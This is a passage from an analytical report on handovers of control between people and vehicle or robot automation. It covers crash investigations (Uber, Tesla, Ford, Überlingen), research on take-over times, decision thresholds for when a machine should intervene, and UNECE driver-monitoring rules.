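The Volvo also had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, suggest that its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. The simulated car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

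Uber and Volvo gave two reasons for not running both systems at once. The systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for which system's commands should take priority. The companies prevented a possible conflict between the two machines by switching one off and leaving its job to a person. That person was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for 34% of the time the vehicle was moving.

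About 19 minutes before the crash, the system signalled that it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. The alert in the crash itself came a fifth of a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or soften the impact. It also criticised Uber for removing the second operator from its test vehicles and for rarely checking what the remaining one was doing. Afterwards, Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking on during tests and let its own system brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash.

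### When Autopilot let go

Tesla's Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring, which Tesla calls Autosteer. The driver has to supervise both. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after several Teslas using it drove into emergency vehicles parked at the scene of earlier accidents.

NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers 16 crashes with first responder or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes with enough data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact.

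Autopilot's disengaging in the last second can't explain why the drivers hadn't reacted in the previous seven seconds, while it was still steering. The timing is therefore poor evidence that disengaging caused these crashes, and it doesn't show why the software disengaged. But it does show that the release was useless as a handover, because nobody could have done much in the time left. A tally of crashes in which Autopilot was on at the moment of impact would also leave out many of these.

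NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports silent disengagement in a wider set of 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. In 111 of them, the driver seems to have switched off Autosteer accidentally by turning the wheel with enough force, while cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed but no longer followed the lane. That is about a fifth of the 579 crashes left after NHTSA's exclusions, such as those in which another vehicle was at fault. Of the 55 cases that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 ended in a crash within five seconds of the override.

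This closely resembles Eastern 401, where force on a wheel also cancelled one function while another carried on and made the machine seem to be in control. Many Tesla owners in Mueller and colleagues' survey wrongly believed that lane centring stayed on while they steered, which would make this mistake easier. The other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested suspended lane centring when the driver steered, then resumed it automatically. That should shorten the time when no one is steering, though it doesn't help a driver who drifts out of the lane before the system resumes.

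None of the 111 crashes was fatal. Crashes in which the front of the Tesla hit something in its path were far deadlier, with 13 fatal crashes among 211. In these, Autopilot often did not respond to the obstacle at all, and neither did the driver. NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard had been visible in 109 cases:

| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
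| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In 82% of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These figures exclude drivers who noticed the obstacle and braked in time to avoid a crash, so they can't show how often drivers fail to take over. But they make it hard to argue that most of the drivers who crashed had no chance to react. In December 2023, Tesla recalled all its models with Autopilot, acknowledging that the system's controls might not be enough to keep drivers supervising it.

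### Investigations and a verdict in 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent cases of mutual ceding involve Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. In both, a Ford travelling at more than 70 mph at night hit a stationary car, and neither the driver nor the Ford braked or steered beforehand. The crashes killed three people. In each case, a driver ahead had swerved around the stationary car moments earlier.

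BlueCruise stayed engaged until these crashes, steering and controlling the speed, but the drivers were responsible for detecting hazards. Ford's collision avoidance systems probably could not handle a stationary car at that speed in the dark. The San Antonio driver was looking at the infotainment screen. The NTSB blamed the Philadelphia crash on alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and on distraction, probably by a phone. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on the automation. It also faulted Ford for letting the system drive about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. The NTSB asked for federal performance standards for partial automation and for mandatory recording of crash data.

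NHTSA is investigating late take-over requests in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which handles more of the driving than Autopilot but still requires supervision. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) describes nine incidents, one fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either didn't detect that its cameras' view had deteriorated or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. It also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

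This failure is harder to fix than a badly timed alarm because the software must detect that its own view has deteriorated in time to request help. The glare that hides a car may also leave too little in the image for the software to detect that anything is missing. According to Tesla's analysis, an update to the detection software might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents. NHTSA stepped up the investigation in March 2026, and its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) shows that it was still collecting evidence from Tesla in July.

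Early accounts of who was in control can be wrong. In *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, Condon (2026) describes a Tesla that hit a house in Katy, Texas, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but the NTSB found that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The driver was controlling the speed, whatever the driver believed, so this was not a mutual ceding of control. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified further deaths from federal filings, but parts of those records are redacted. The word "engaged" in such a filing does not establish what the software and the driver were each doing.

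Courts have begun to divide the blame between drivers and manufacturers. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, and the driver two-thirds. The driver had been using Autopilot with a foot on the accelerator and was reaching for a dropped phone when the car ran through a junction and killed a woman standing beside a parked vehicle. Tesla said it would appeal. The jury's percentages determine who pays and don't measure what caused the crash, but the jury did reject the idea that a driver's obvious negligence clears the designer of responsibility.

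### How long a take-over takes

Researchers usually measure take-over time from the machine's request, or from the moment the hazard appears, to the driver's first braking or steering. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments. The average take-over time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from less than one second to almost 20.

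Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing another task that required looking away. Age had no consistent effect. Take-over times also varied more in conditions where the average was longer, so a design based on the average driver gives some drivers too little time.

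The 2.7 seconds is easy to misread because take-over time depends on urgency. People who have plenty of time tend to use it, so a long take-over time may mean that the driver was relaxed rather than incapable. A short time may mean only that the experiment forced a quick reaction. The effect of practice suggests that drivers perform better in experiments than they would on the road, because someone whose car has never requested a take-over in a year of commuting has had no practice.

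Suppose a car is travelling at 120 km/h towards a stationary vehicle that is blocking its lane, and it keeps its speed until the driver acts. If the take-over lasts 2.7 seconds, the car travels 90 metres in that time. If the driver then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs another 79 metres to stop. The take-over request must therefore come at least 169 metres before the obstacle, or 5.1 seconds at that speed.

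| Request comes | Distance to the obstacle | Distance left when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s before | 33 m | None | Impact at 120 km/h |
| 3 s before | 100 m | 10 m | Impact at 112 km/h |
| 4 s before | 133 m | 43 m | Impact at 81 km/h |
| 5 s before | 167 m | 77 m | Impact at 22 km/h |
| 6 s before | 200 m | 110 m | Stops 31 m short |

With a five-second warning, a driver who needs five seconds to start braking, instead of 2.7, would hit the obstacle at almost full speed. That driver would need about 7.4 seconds of warning to stop in time. Swerving can take less distance than stopping, but the driver must know whether the next lane is free.

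That knowledge is part of what researchers call situation awareness. According to de Winter and colleagues, a driver has to perceive what matters on the road, understand what it means and anticipate what will happen next. In their example, a driver with good situation awareness sees that a parked car's front wheels are turned, realises that the car may pull out and gets ready to brake. Take-over time measures only when the driver starts to act, so a driver can have a short take-over time and still do the wrong thing.

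Having hands on the wheel does not mean a driver is ready to take over. In all 11 of the first-responder crashes with detailed data, NHTSA found that the car had registered the driver's hands on the wheel before impact, yet none of the drivers took evasive action while there was time. Four had received no visual or audible alert during their last stretch on Autopilot. The system judged engagement by contact with the wheel, so these drivers passed its test without adequately supervising the car, which the test was supposed to ensure.

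Looking at the road is a better sign, but it isn't enough if it comes late. The operator in Tempe looked up about one second before the impact and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it. But automation doesn't always reduce awareness. De Winter and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers with a reason to stay attentive were more aware of their surroundings when the car was driving itself, probably because they no longer had to put effort into steering.

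## Deciding when the machine should take over, ask or hold back

Uber's engineers delayed emergency braking by one second because they worried about false alarms, and in Tempe that second was most of the time left before the crash. Designers of any machine that can take control have to weigh needless interventions against missed ones.

### Weighing the two mistakes

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz set out a rule for deciding when a machine should take over, ask or hold back. His example was LookOut, a program that worked alongside the email program Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that the user would want to schedule something. Depending on the result, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and drafted an appointment.

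Suppose *p* is the probability that intervention is needed, C_false is the cost of intervening needlessly, and C_miss is the cost of holding back when intervention is needed. The expected cost of intervening is (1 − *p*) × C_false, and the expected cost of holding back is *p* × C_miss. Intervening is therefore better when

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Horvitz's own equations use the values of the four possible outcomes but give the same threshold. If a missed intervention does nine times as much harm as a needless one, the threshold is 0.1. Most interventions may then be needless, as with alarms for rare hazards. If this leads people to switch the machine off, C_false should include the resulting harm.

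The harm a mistake does also depends on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is worse for a user who is concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold, while a missed action is worse for a user in a hurry, which lowers it. If a needless takeover does 6 units of harm instead of 1 while an operator is reading a hazard sign, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.4. A machine can also reduce the harm of a wrong guess by doing less. When LookOut couldn't work out the exact time of a meeting, it showed the user the relevant week.

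### When asking is worth the time

Asking first is usually better than acting needlessly but worse than acting immediately when action is needed. The machine should therefore ask when the probability that intervention is needed falls in a middle range. The next table keeps the penalties of 1 and 9 and assumes a penalty of 0.2 for a needless question. Asking also carries a penalty when intervention is needed, because it delays the intervention.

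| Cost of the delay when intervention is needed | Hold back if *p* is | Ask if *p* is | Act if *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 2.4% | 2.4% to 44% | Above 44% |
| 5 | Below 4.8% | 4.8% to 14% | Above 14% |
| 8 | Below 10% | Never | Above 10% |

With these penalties, asking is never the best choice once the penalty for delay exceeds 7.2. A calendar program nearly always has time to ask, unlike a car about to hit something.

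Timing matters even when nothing is urgent. Horvitz found that people took longer to be ready for scheduling help when a message was long, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. If the user didn't answer, LookOut withdrew the offer. That is harmless when the task is scheduling an appointment, but it could be dangerous when a vehicle needs a driver to take over.

### A partner who may act or override

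The basic rule ignores what the person will do. Suppose that if the machine holds back when intervention is needed, the person deals with the problem with probability *r*. The expected cost of holding back then falls, and the threshold becomes C_false / (C_false + (1 − *r*) × C_miss). With C_false = 1 and C_miss = 9, the threshold rises from 0.1 when the person never acts to 0.27 when *r* is 0.7, and to 0.53 when *r* is 0.9.

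A machine with an attentive partner should therefore hold back more. But if the person has come to rely on the machine and its designers overestimate *r*, both the person and the machine may fail to act.

Overrides can lower the threshold at which the machine should intervene. If the person cancels 80% of needless interventions but only 20% of needed ones, the threshold falls from 0.1 to about 0.03, because most needless interventions then do little damage. If the person cancels both kinds equally often, the threshold stays at 0.1 and the machine is less useful. Neither figure includes the harm done by the struggle itself, such as the robot collisions that happened while Rothfuß's operators were fighting over the mode. People also don't always cancel the right interventions. In the emergency steering experiment that de Winter cites, drivers often interfered with correct swerves.

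### Who should have the final word

This kind of calculation treats a person's consent as one more cost or benefit, but many people who work on automation think it matters more. Jiang and Odom (2018), in *Toward Initiative Decision-Making for Distributed Human-Robot Teams*, contrast two positions. Under Billings's principles of human-centred automation, the human operator is the final authority and alone decides when and how the automation changes. Moray and colleagues argue that automation must have final authority when time is critical.

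In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) defend machine authority with a model of a driver who hasn't braked although the car ahead is slowing sharply. A warning prevents the crash only if the car detects the danger, the car detects that the driver isn't braking, and the driver responds in time. Automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver's response. If the car makes both judgments correctly 95% of the time and 80% of drivers respond to a warning, braking prevents 95% of these crashes and warning prevents 76%.

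Needless braking is as common as needless warnings, though, and it can cause a rear-end collision, whereas a needless warning is mostly an annoyance. In the model, braking prevents more of the crashes it is meant to prevent, but this doesn't establish that it is better overall. Inagaki and Sheridan note that a car can reduce false alarms by waiting to collect more information. But waiting leaves the driver less time to react to a warning, so the later the decision, the stronger the case for letting the car act.

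They also object to blaming someone for failing to act in an extremely short time merely because that person had full authority. The objection is strong because formal authority is of little use without time to exercise it.

The best reason to give humans the final word is that a machine's own data may not reveal its mistakes. MCAS, for example, acted on a false sensor reading, and only the pilots could have recognized that the aircraft wasn't stalling. Responsibility is another reason. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control at all times, and it would be unfair to hold them to this if the car could overrule them.

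Separating consent before an action from the power to cancel it afterwards resolves part of the disagreement. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that the machine could act without asking while the human can still take back control. They apply this to a driver who starts to change lanes in front of a faster car. Like the limits on airliners, the protection can be hard, so the car ignores the driver's steering for a while, or soft, so the wheel only becomes stiffer.

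Hard protection prevents more crashes in their model, but drivers in simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai did not fully accept it, even though the simulated computer never made a mistake. The same drivers readily accepted automatic braking. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but may resist one that stops them from doing what they want to do. Soft protection leaves the final decision to the driver, but a driver who hasn't noticed the faster car may override it. The power to override is most valuable when the person has time to judge the situation and information that the machine lacks.

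### Making control part of the calculation

A takeover affects both the next action and who will be in control afterwards. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) therefore models the system's state as both what the vehicle is doing and who is in charge of it. The model works backwards from the end of the task to find the choice at each step that gives the lowest total penalty. A human takeover attempt adds a penalty *h*, which stands for things like the effort of switching attention, and the automation's part in a handover adds a penalty *a*.

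Suppose that the automation is in control, and that having the human in control instead would save an amount *D* over the rest of the task. The team has three sensible options:

- Leaving the automation in control saves nothing.
- If the human tries to override and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected saving is *pD* − *h*.
- An agreed handover always succeeds and saves *D* − *h* − *a*.

Overriding beats doing nothing if *D* is more than *h*/*p*, and it beats an agreed handover if *D* is less than *a*/(1 − *p*). Both can be true only if *p* is greater than *h*/(*h* + *a*). If *h* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.2, for example, *p* must be greater than 0.6. With *p* = 0.7, overriding is best when *D* is between 0.43 and 0.67.

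*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, a companion paper by Banik and Hovakimyan, uses the same equations but interprets *p* as the human's propensity to override, which depends on things like trust and workload. The threshold doesn't fit that interpretation well, because the equations count *h* even when control doesn't change hands. This makes sense if a person presses a takeover button that sometimes fails, but a person who never reaches for the button hasn't made the effort. If *h* is counted only when the override happens, the expected benefit is *p*(*D* − *h*), which is positive whenever *D* exceeds *h*, however small *p* is, so the threshold disappears.

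The companion paper suggests estimating the propensity from how often the human overrides when the automation hasn't asked for a handover, and alerting the human if the estimate is too low. But an operator who rarely overrides because the automation is doing well would get the same low estimate as one who has stopped paying attention.

The printed switching rule also seems to contain a mistake. When *p* is below the threshold, it recommends an agreed handover whenever *D* exceeds *a*/(1 − *p*), even if the saving is less than the full cost of *h* + *a*. With *p* = 0.3 and *D* = 0.4, following the rule would incur a cost of 0.5 to save 0.4.

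The companion paper tests the method on a simulated four-rotor drone that moves only up and down and has to descend to a target height. The "human" is a second control program that corrects errors faster but at a higher cost. Its *p* is 0.3 at the start, 0.7 in the middle and 0.4 near the end. The table shows averages over 1,000 simulated runs.

| Strategy | Total cost | Switches per run | Time under "human" control |
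|---|---|---|---|
| Automation only | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| "Human" only | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Switch when the error crosses a fixed limit | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

Flip-Team's cost was 6% lower than that of the "human" alone and 11% lower than that of the automation alone. The paper's conclusion gives savings of 35% and 47%, which don't match these results. Switching on error alone did worst, as one might expect from the Birmingham robot's older software. But the descent lasts three seconds, about as long as drivers take on average to resume control of a car, so a real person could hardly switch in and out like the simulated one. The reported policy also has the "human" trying to override from the start, when *p* is only 0.3, although the paper's threshold of 0.6 rules this out.

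Banik and Hovakimyan simulated a car keeping to its lane and report a worst-case cost 19% lower than with automation alone, but only about 1% lower than with the human alone. In this simulation, *p* is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.67, so overriding is never the best choice and only agreed handovers are tested.

More fundamentally, the model assumes that the human and the automation have the same goal. It can help decide when the benefits of changing control outweigh the drawbacks, but not whose goal should prevail when the human wants to read a sign and the automation is set to move on.

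### A search robot that takes over

Jiang and Odom's model takes into account what the operator is trying to do. A remote operator drives a robot searching for disaster victims, and at each step the software either follows the operator's command or takes over. The choice depends on whether the operator is searching nearby or moving to a new area, how much of the surroundings the camera has already covered, and whether the robot has found a victim. If the operator spends too long in one place, the robot can leave for unexplored ground.

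The operator's commands pass through the robot, so the software can use them directly instead of modelling the operator's beliefs. This avoids an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs.

They tested the method with three simulated operators in an area of about 60 by 60 metres with ten victims. The novice moved at random, the expert knew where the victims were, and the intermediate operator behaved like the novice half the time and like the expert the other half. Over 30 simulated runs, letting the robot take over significantly improved the search for the novice and the intermediate operator. It made no significant difference for the expert, and the robot rarely intervened in the expert's runs.

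The software therefore held back when the operator was doing well, which the older Birmingham software often failed to do. But a random driver is easy to improve on, and the simulated operators didn't resist when the robot took over. The model also gives rewards only for finding victims, with no penalty for annoying the operator. A real operator studying a hazard sign might seem to be lingering in a searched area, and the robot could then make the same mistake as the Birmingham software.

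### Acting at the last moment

Designers can also fix priorities in advance. With emergency braking, the car takes priority if a crash is close and the driver hasn't responded. This seldom needs to cause a fight for control, because a driver who is also braking wants the car to slow down. Inagaki and Sheridan note that a car can easily detect whether its driver is braking, and that if it gets this wrong, the driver may only feel the car slow more than expected. Emergency steering can more easily cause a fight, because the driver and the car may steer to different sides.

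How long the car can wait before braking depends on its speed. A car travelling at speed *v* towards a stationary obstacle, and able to brake at a steady rate *b*, needs a distance of *v*²/2*b* to stop, so it must start braking at least *v*/2*b* seconds before it would otherwise hit the obstacle. At 50 km/h, with braking at 7 metres per second squared, that is one second. A driver who hears a warning at that moment and takes a second to react would start braking only on impact. At 120 km/h, the car must start braking 2.4 seconds before impact, when it has had less time to rule out a false alarm and the driver may still be planning to swerve.

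The automatic ground-collision avoidance system in the US Air Force's F-16 fighter compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, though the pilot can override it. Because it acts late, it doesn't interfere with most deliberate low flying. In 2016, it saved a student pilot who had passed out during a hard turn over Arizona and could not have responded to a warning or given consent. That rescue is a good argument for acting without consent, but it doesn't show how often the system pulls up needlessly.

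### Überlingen, 2002

A fixed priority prevents conflict only if everyone knows and follows it. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing paths at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had TCAS, a collision avoidance system that issues orders but leaves the flying to the crew. The two systems coordinate, so if one orders a climb, the other orders a descent. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute before they collided.

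| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins telling the crew to descend quickly | – |
| 21:34:56 | The crew starts to descend; TCAS orders a climb | TCAS orders a descent, which the crew begins about two seconds later |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order to descend | – |
| 21:35:10 | – | TCAS orders a faster descent |
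| 21:35:19 | – | The crew reports the TCAS descent by radio |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders a faster climb | – |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb. The instructor, who was in command, replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller.

The BFU could not establish why the instructor chose the controller's order. The instructor may have had great confidence in air traffic control, doubted TCAS, or not known that the Boeing would normally receive the opposite order. The Tupolev's pilots had attended a course on TCAS but had not practised responding to it in a simulator.

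The written rules didn't settle the matter either. One passage in the Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS order, but another called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions and TCAS a help when pilots had no contact with controllers. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup", and the international rules let pilots use their best judgment.

The BFU concluded that the only sensible rule is for crews to follow the TCAS order at once and tell the controller afterwards. It accepted in principle that pilots should have the final decision, but observed that they have no better basis for deciding than TCAS provides. This is persuasive because the two aircraft's TCAS orders are safe as a pair, so a crew that follows its own judgment or a controller's instead also makes the other crew's manoeuvre dangerous. The rule still needs exceptions for other emergencies,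 and the BFU noted that the manual's prohibition didn't mention conflicting warnings, such as one about the ground.

Even with a clear rule for pilots, the controller would not have known what was happening. TCAS didn't send its orders to the ground automatically, and the radar display didn't show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. The controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. After seeing the Tupolev descend, the controller considered the problem solved, turned to another aircraft and didn't hear the Boeing crew's report. The BFU lists the late instruction to descend, the staffing, the Tupolev crew's response and the contradictory rules among the causes.

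TCAS could also reverse its instructions if a crew did the opposite, but only if, among other conditions, the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. Its designers had added these conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made crews trust it less. Because the aircraft were descending together, the conditions were never met, and TCAS kept instructing the Tupolev to climb.

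## Handover procedures, status displays and attention monitoring

The Boeing crew at Überlingen reported their descent by radio, but the controller had turned to another aircraft and didn't hear them. Sending a message is only one part of handing over control. A complete handover has six steps, each of which prevents a different failure.

| Step | What has to happen | What can follow if it is missing | Example |
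|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The agent in control recognizes early enough that it must hand over | It carries on until it fails, and nobody is ready | Tesla's software losing its view in glare |
| Signal | The other agent gets a request that is hard to miss | Control lapses unnoticed | Eastern 401's altitude hold |
| Confirm | The receiver shows that it is able and willing | Control goes to someone who can't use it | The Birmingham operator busy with a puzzle |
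| Transfer | The old controller lets go once the new one has taken over | Letting go early leaves a gap, and holding on too long starts a fight | Autopilot letting go less than a second before impact |
| Verify | Someone checks that the receiver's inputs are working | The receiver has the controls but can't change anything | The Ethiopian crew's immovable trim wheel |
| Fall back | The machine does something safe if nobody answers | The request goes unanswered and nobody acts | Uber's vehicle leaving hard braking to its operator |

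The signal should also include what the receiver needs to know, such as the repeated trimming that the Lion Air captain apparently didn't mention.

Detecting the need for a handover early makes every later step easier. Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2020) propose in *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* that a car simulate where its current decisions lead. A second program compares the predicted states with descriptions of dangerous situations and rates the route by the number and severity of those it finds. If the car couldn't cope, the planner looks for an alternative, which avoids some handovers. This should work for roadworks that the car can anticipate, but it won't help with hazards that the model doesn't describe or the sensors don't detect.

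### How pilots exchange the controls

The same problems can occur without automation when two pilots each have a set of controls. Flying, an aviation magazine, warns that a misunderstanding can leave both pilots trying to fly the aircraft, or neither. The FAA's remedy is a three-step spoken exchange. An instructor who wants the student to fly says, "You have the flight controls." The student takes hold and answers, "I have the flight controls." The instructor repeats, "You have the flight controls," and looks to check that the student has them. When handing control back, the student keeps flying until the instructor has claimed the controls aloud.

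The instructor knows from the student's answer that it is safe to let go. When the instructor repeats the phrase, the student knows that the instructor heard the answer and so should no longer be flying. Halpern and Moses proved that no number of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain, but pilots sitting side by side can also see each other's hands and feel each other's inputs.

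The wording pilots use to hand over control is deliberately rigid. The U.S. Navy's *Assuming Control Of The Aircraft*, part of a training manual, lets either pilot start the exchange but requires the word "controls" and rules out vague substitutes such as "it". Navy pilots use the same procedure in every type of aircraft. Car drivers have no such standard. For example, steering by hand switches off lane centring in a Tesla but not in a Ford.

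A verbal handover isn't enough if the previous controller doesn't let go of the controls. In *You have the flight controls*, published by AOPA, an American pilots' association, an instructor describes a practical test in which the other pilot's hands and feet kept creeping back to the controls. The instructor advises making sure both pilots know "who is not supposed to be in control".

A car could follow a similar procedure. It would ask the driver to take over, but would keep steering until the driver was holding the wheel and looking at the road. It would then gradually reduce its steering torque while checking that the driver was keeping the car in its lane, and announce when it had stopped steering. If the car began to drift, it would resume steering and ask again. A button press would be a poor substitute for these checks because it doesn't show that the driver is watching the road or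 can keep the car in its lane. The brief period when both are steering is harmless on a straight road, but the driver and the car could fight over the wheel if the driver took over in order to swerve.

### Showing who is in control and what comes next

A status display can show who controls each function, what the machine is about to do and how close it is to its limits. A single "on" light isn't enough when a machine can drop one function and keep the others, as the autopilot did on Eastern 401.

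People may not understand even an accurate display if they miss the reason behind it, as some of the Toulouse operators did. Koo and colleagues (2015) also found evidence that reasons matter when they had a simulated car explain its automatic braking aloud. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ("The car is braking") drove poorly. Those who heard only why ("Obstacle ahead") drove better and liked the message more. Hearing both led to the safest driving but also to more negative feelings.

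Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested a display of how well the automation was performing in simulated snow. Drivers who had the display took over faster when they needed to, although they spent less time looking at the road. They also trusted the automation less. This is a good result as long as the display is accurate. If it wrongly shows that the automation is performing well, a driver who watches the display instead of the road loses the chance to notice the problem.

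Some additions to a display don't help. Skitka's "Verify" prompt had no effect, perhaps because a message that never changes gives no information about when to check.

It is also unclear when an explanation should come. Wiehr and colleagues plan to compare a plain beep with a beep preceded by an early request, a beep followed by an explanation, and a combination of the two, but they report no results. An explanation that arrives with the beep takes up the driver's attention just when it is needed most, so the early request seems better.

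### Monitoring the driver

Many cars check for attention by measuring the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. The sensor can miss a hand that rests lightly on the wheel, and it can't detect whether the driver is looking at the road.

In an IIHS field study, fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Fast Company Middle East reports that they covered over 12,000 miles with Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. They took about three seconds to respond, usually by nudging the wheel. According to Quartz, roughly half of the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Sixteen warnings escalated until the car locked the driver out of Autopilot.

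Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders rose by 26% and the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%. Drivers were also taking their hands off the wheel sooner after each warning stopped, so a manufacturer that counted only escalations would mistakenly conclude that they had become more attentive. IIHS president David Harkey said the drivers had learned that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

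The warnings therefore changed behaviour, though mostly the behaviour the sensor measured. The study had 14 drivers and no comparison group without reminders, so it can't show that the reminders were useless. Drivers might have paid even less attention without them.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports on a companion study of 29 volunteers who used Volvo's Pilot Assist for a month. One of the three groups was distracted for more than 30% of the time the system was on. The groups had different versions of the software, but the researchers couldn't say whether that explained the differences between them. An earlier IIHS study with Volvo found that signs of disengagement more than doubled over a month, so attention measured on a first drive is a poor guide to attention later.

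A camera pointed at the driver's eyes is harder to fool with a nudge of the steering wheel, but it measures where the driver is looking, not what the driver has noticed. The Birmingham robot's webcam made no reliable difference by itself. Ford's BlueCruise also uses a camera, yet the San Antonio driver was looking at the infotainment screen.

### The UN rules in force in 2026

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) administers vehicle regulations that many countries apply, though the United States does not. Two of these regulations cover the handovers discussed here.

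UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on motorway-type roads until it prompts the driver to take over. Its current main version, the 01 series of amendments, has been in force since January 2023. Regulation No. 171 covers driver assistance that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Its 01 series became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025; text in Official Journal of the European Union, 2025).

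| | Automated lane keeping (No. 157) | Driver assistance (No. 171) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is driving | The car, until the driver takes over | The driver, at all times |
| Request to the driver | A take-over request, which must escalate within 4 seconds | Requests to hold the wheel or look at the road, then an alert to take over the steering |
| Time before a safe stop begins | At least 10 seconds after the request, except after a severe failure | At most 10 seconds after the first escalated warning |
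| Steering override | Must need enough force to prevent accidental overrides | Must need no more than 50 newtons |
| Safe stop | Hazard lights on; braking normally no harder than 4 metres per second squared | In a suitable stopping area, chosen to minimise risk |

One ten-second limit is a minimum because a car that can drive itself can wait for the driver, and the regulation requires it to keep driving during the request. The other is a maximum because a car that depends on supervision becomes more dangerous the longer nobody supervises it.

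Before an event that an automated lane-keeping car can plan for, such as the end of the motorway, the car must request that the driver take over early enough that it can still stop in time if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 metres per second squared, so the request must come more than half a kilometre ahead. UNECE also requires built-in screens that the driver is using for other things to switch off when the request begins. If the driver takes hold of the wheel in response, the car may hand over control only after confirming that the driver is attentive.

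Regulation No. 171 covers the harder case, in which drivers may stop paying attention without any request from the car. The 01 series lets manufacturers suspend the hands-on requests on motorways. The next table shows the latest times at which such a car must respond if the driver looks away at 130 km/h and does not look back at the road.

| Latest time after looking away | What the car must do | Distance travelled |
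|---|---|---|
| 3.5 s | Ask the driver to look at the road | 126 m |
| 6.5 s | Escalate the request with sound or vibration | 235 m |
| 11.5 s | Tell the driver to take over the steering | 415 m |
| 16.5 s | Begin a safe stop | 596 m |

These limits suit a driver who has fallen ill or asleep on a clear road, but they give much less protection against a sudden obstacle. NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard was visible before the crash in 109 Autopilot crashes. In 50 of them it was visible for less than five seconds, so a driver who looked away just as it appeared might get the first warning only about a second before impact.

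Several provisions deal with tricks that drivers learn. Manufacturers must design the car so that tapping the wheel doesn't pass for holding it. If a driver looks back at the road after a warning, then looks away for one second within the next two, the car must warn them again immediately. Looking at the instrument panel doesn't count as watching the road. The car must also warn a driver whose gaze stays fixed for a long time while it has suspended hands-on requests. The regulation's original version, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), states that monitoring systems can't directly detect when a driver's mind has wandered.

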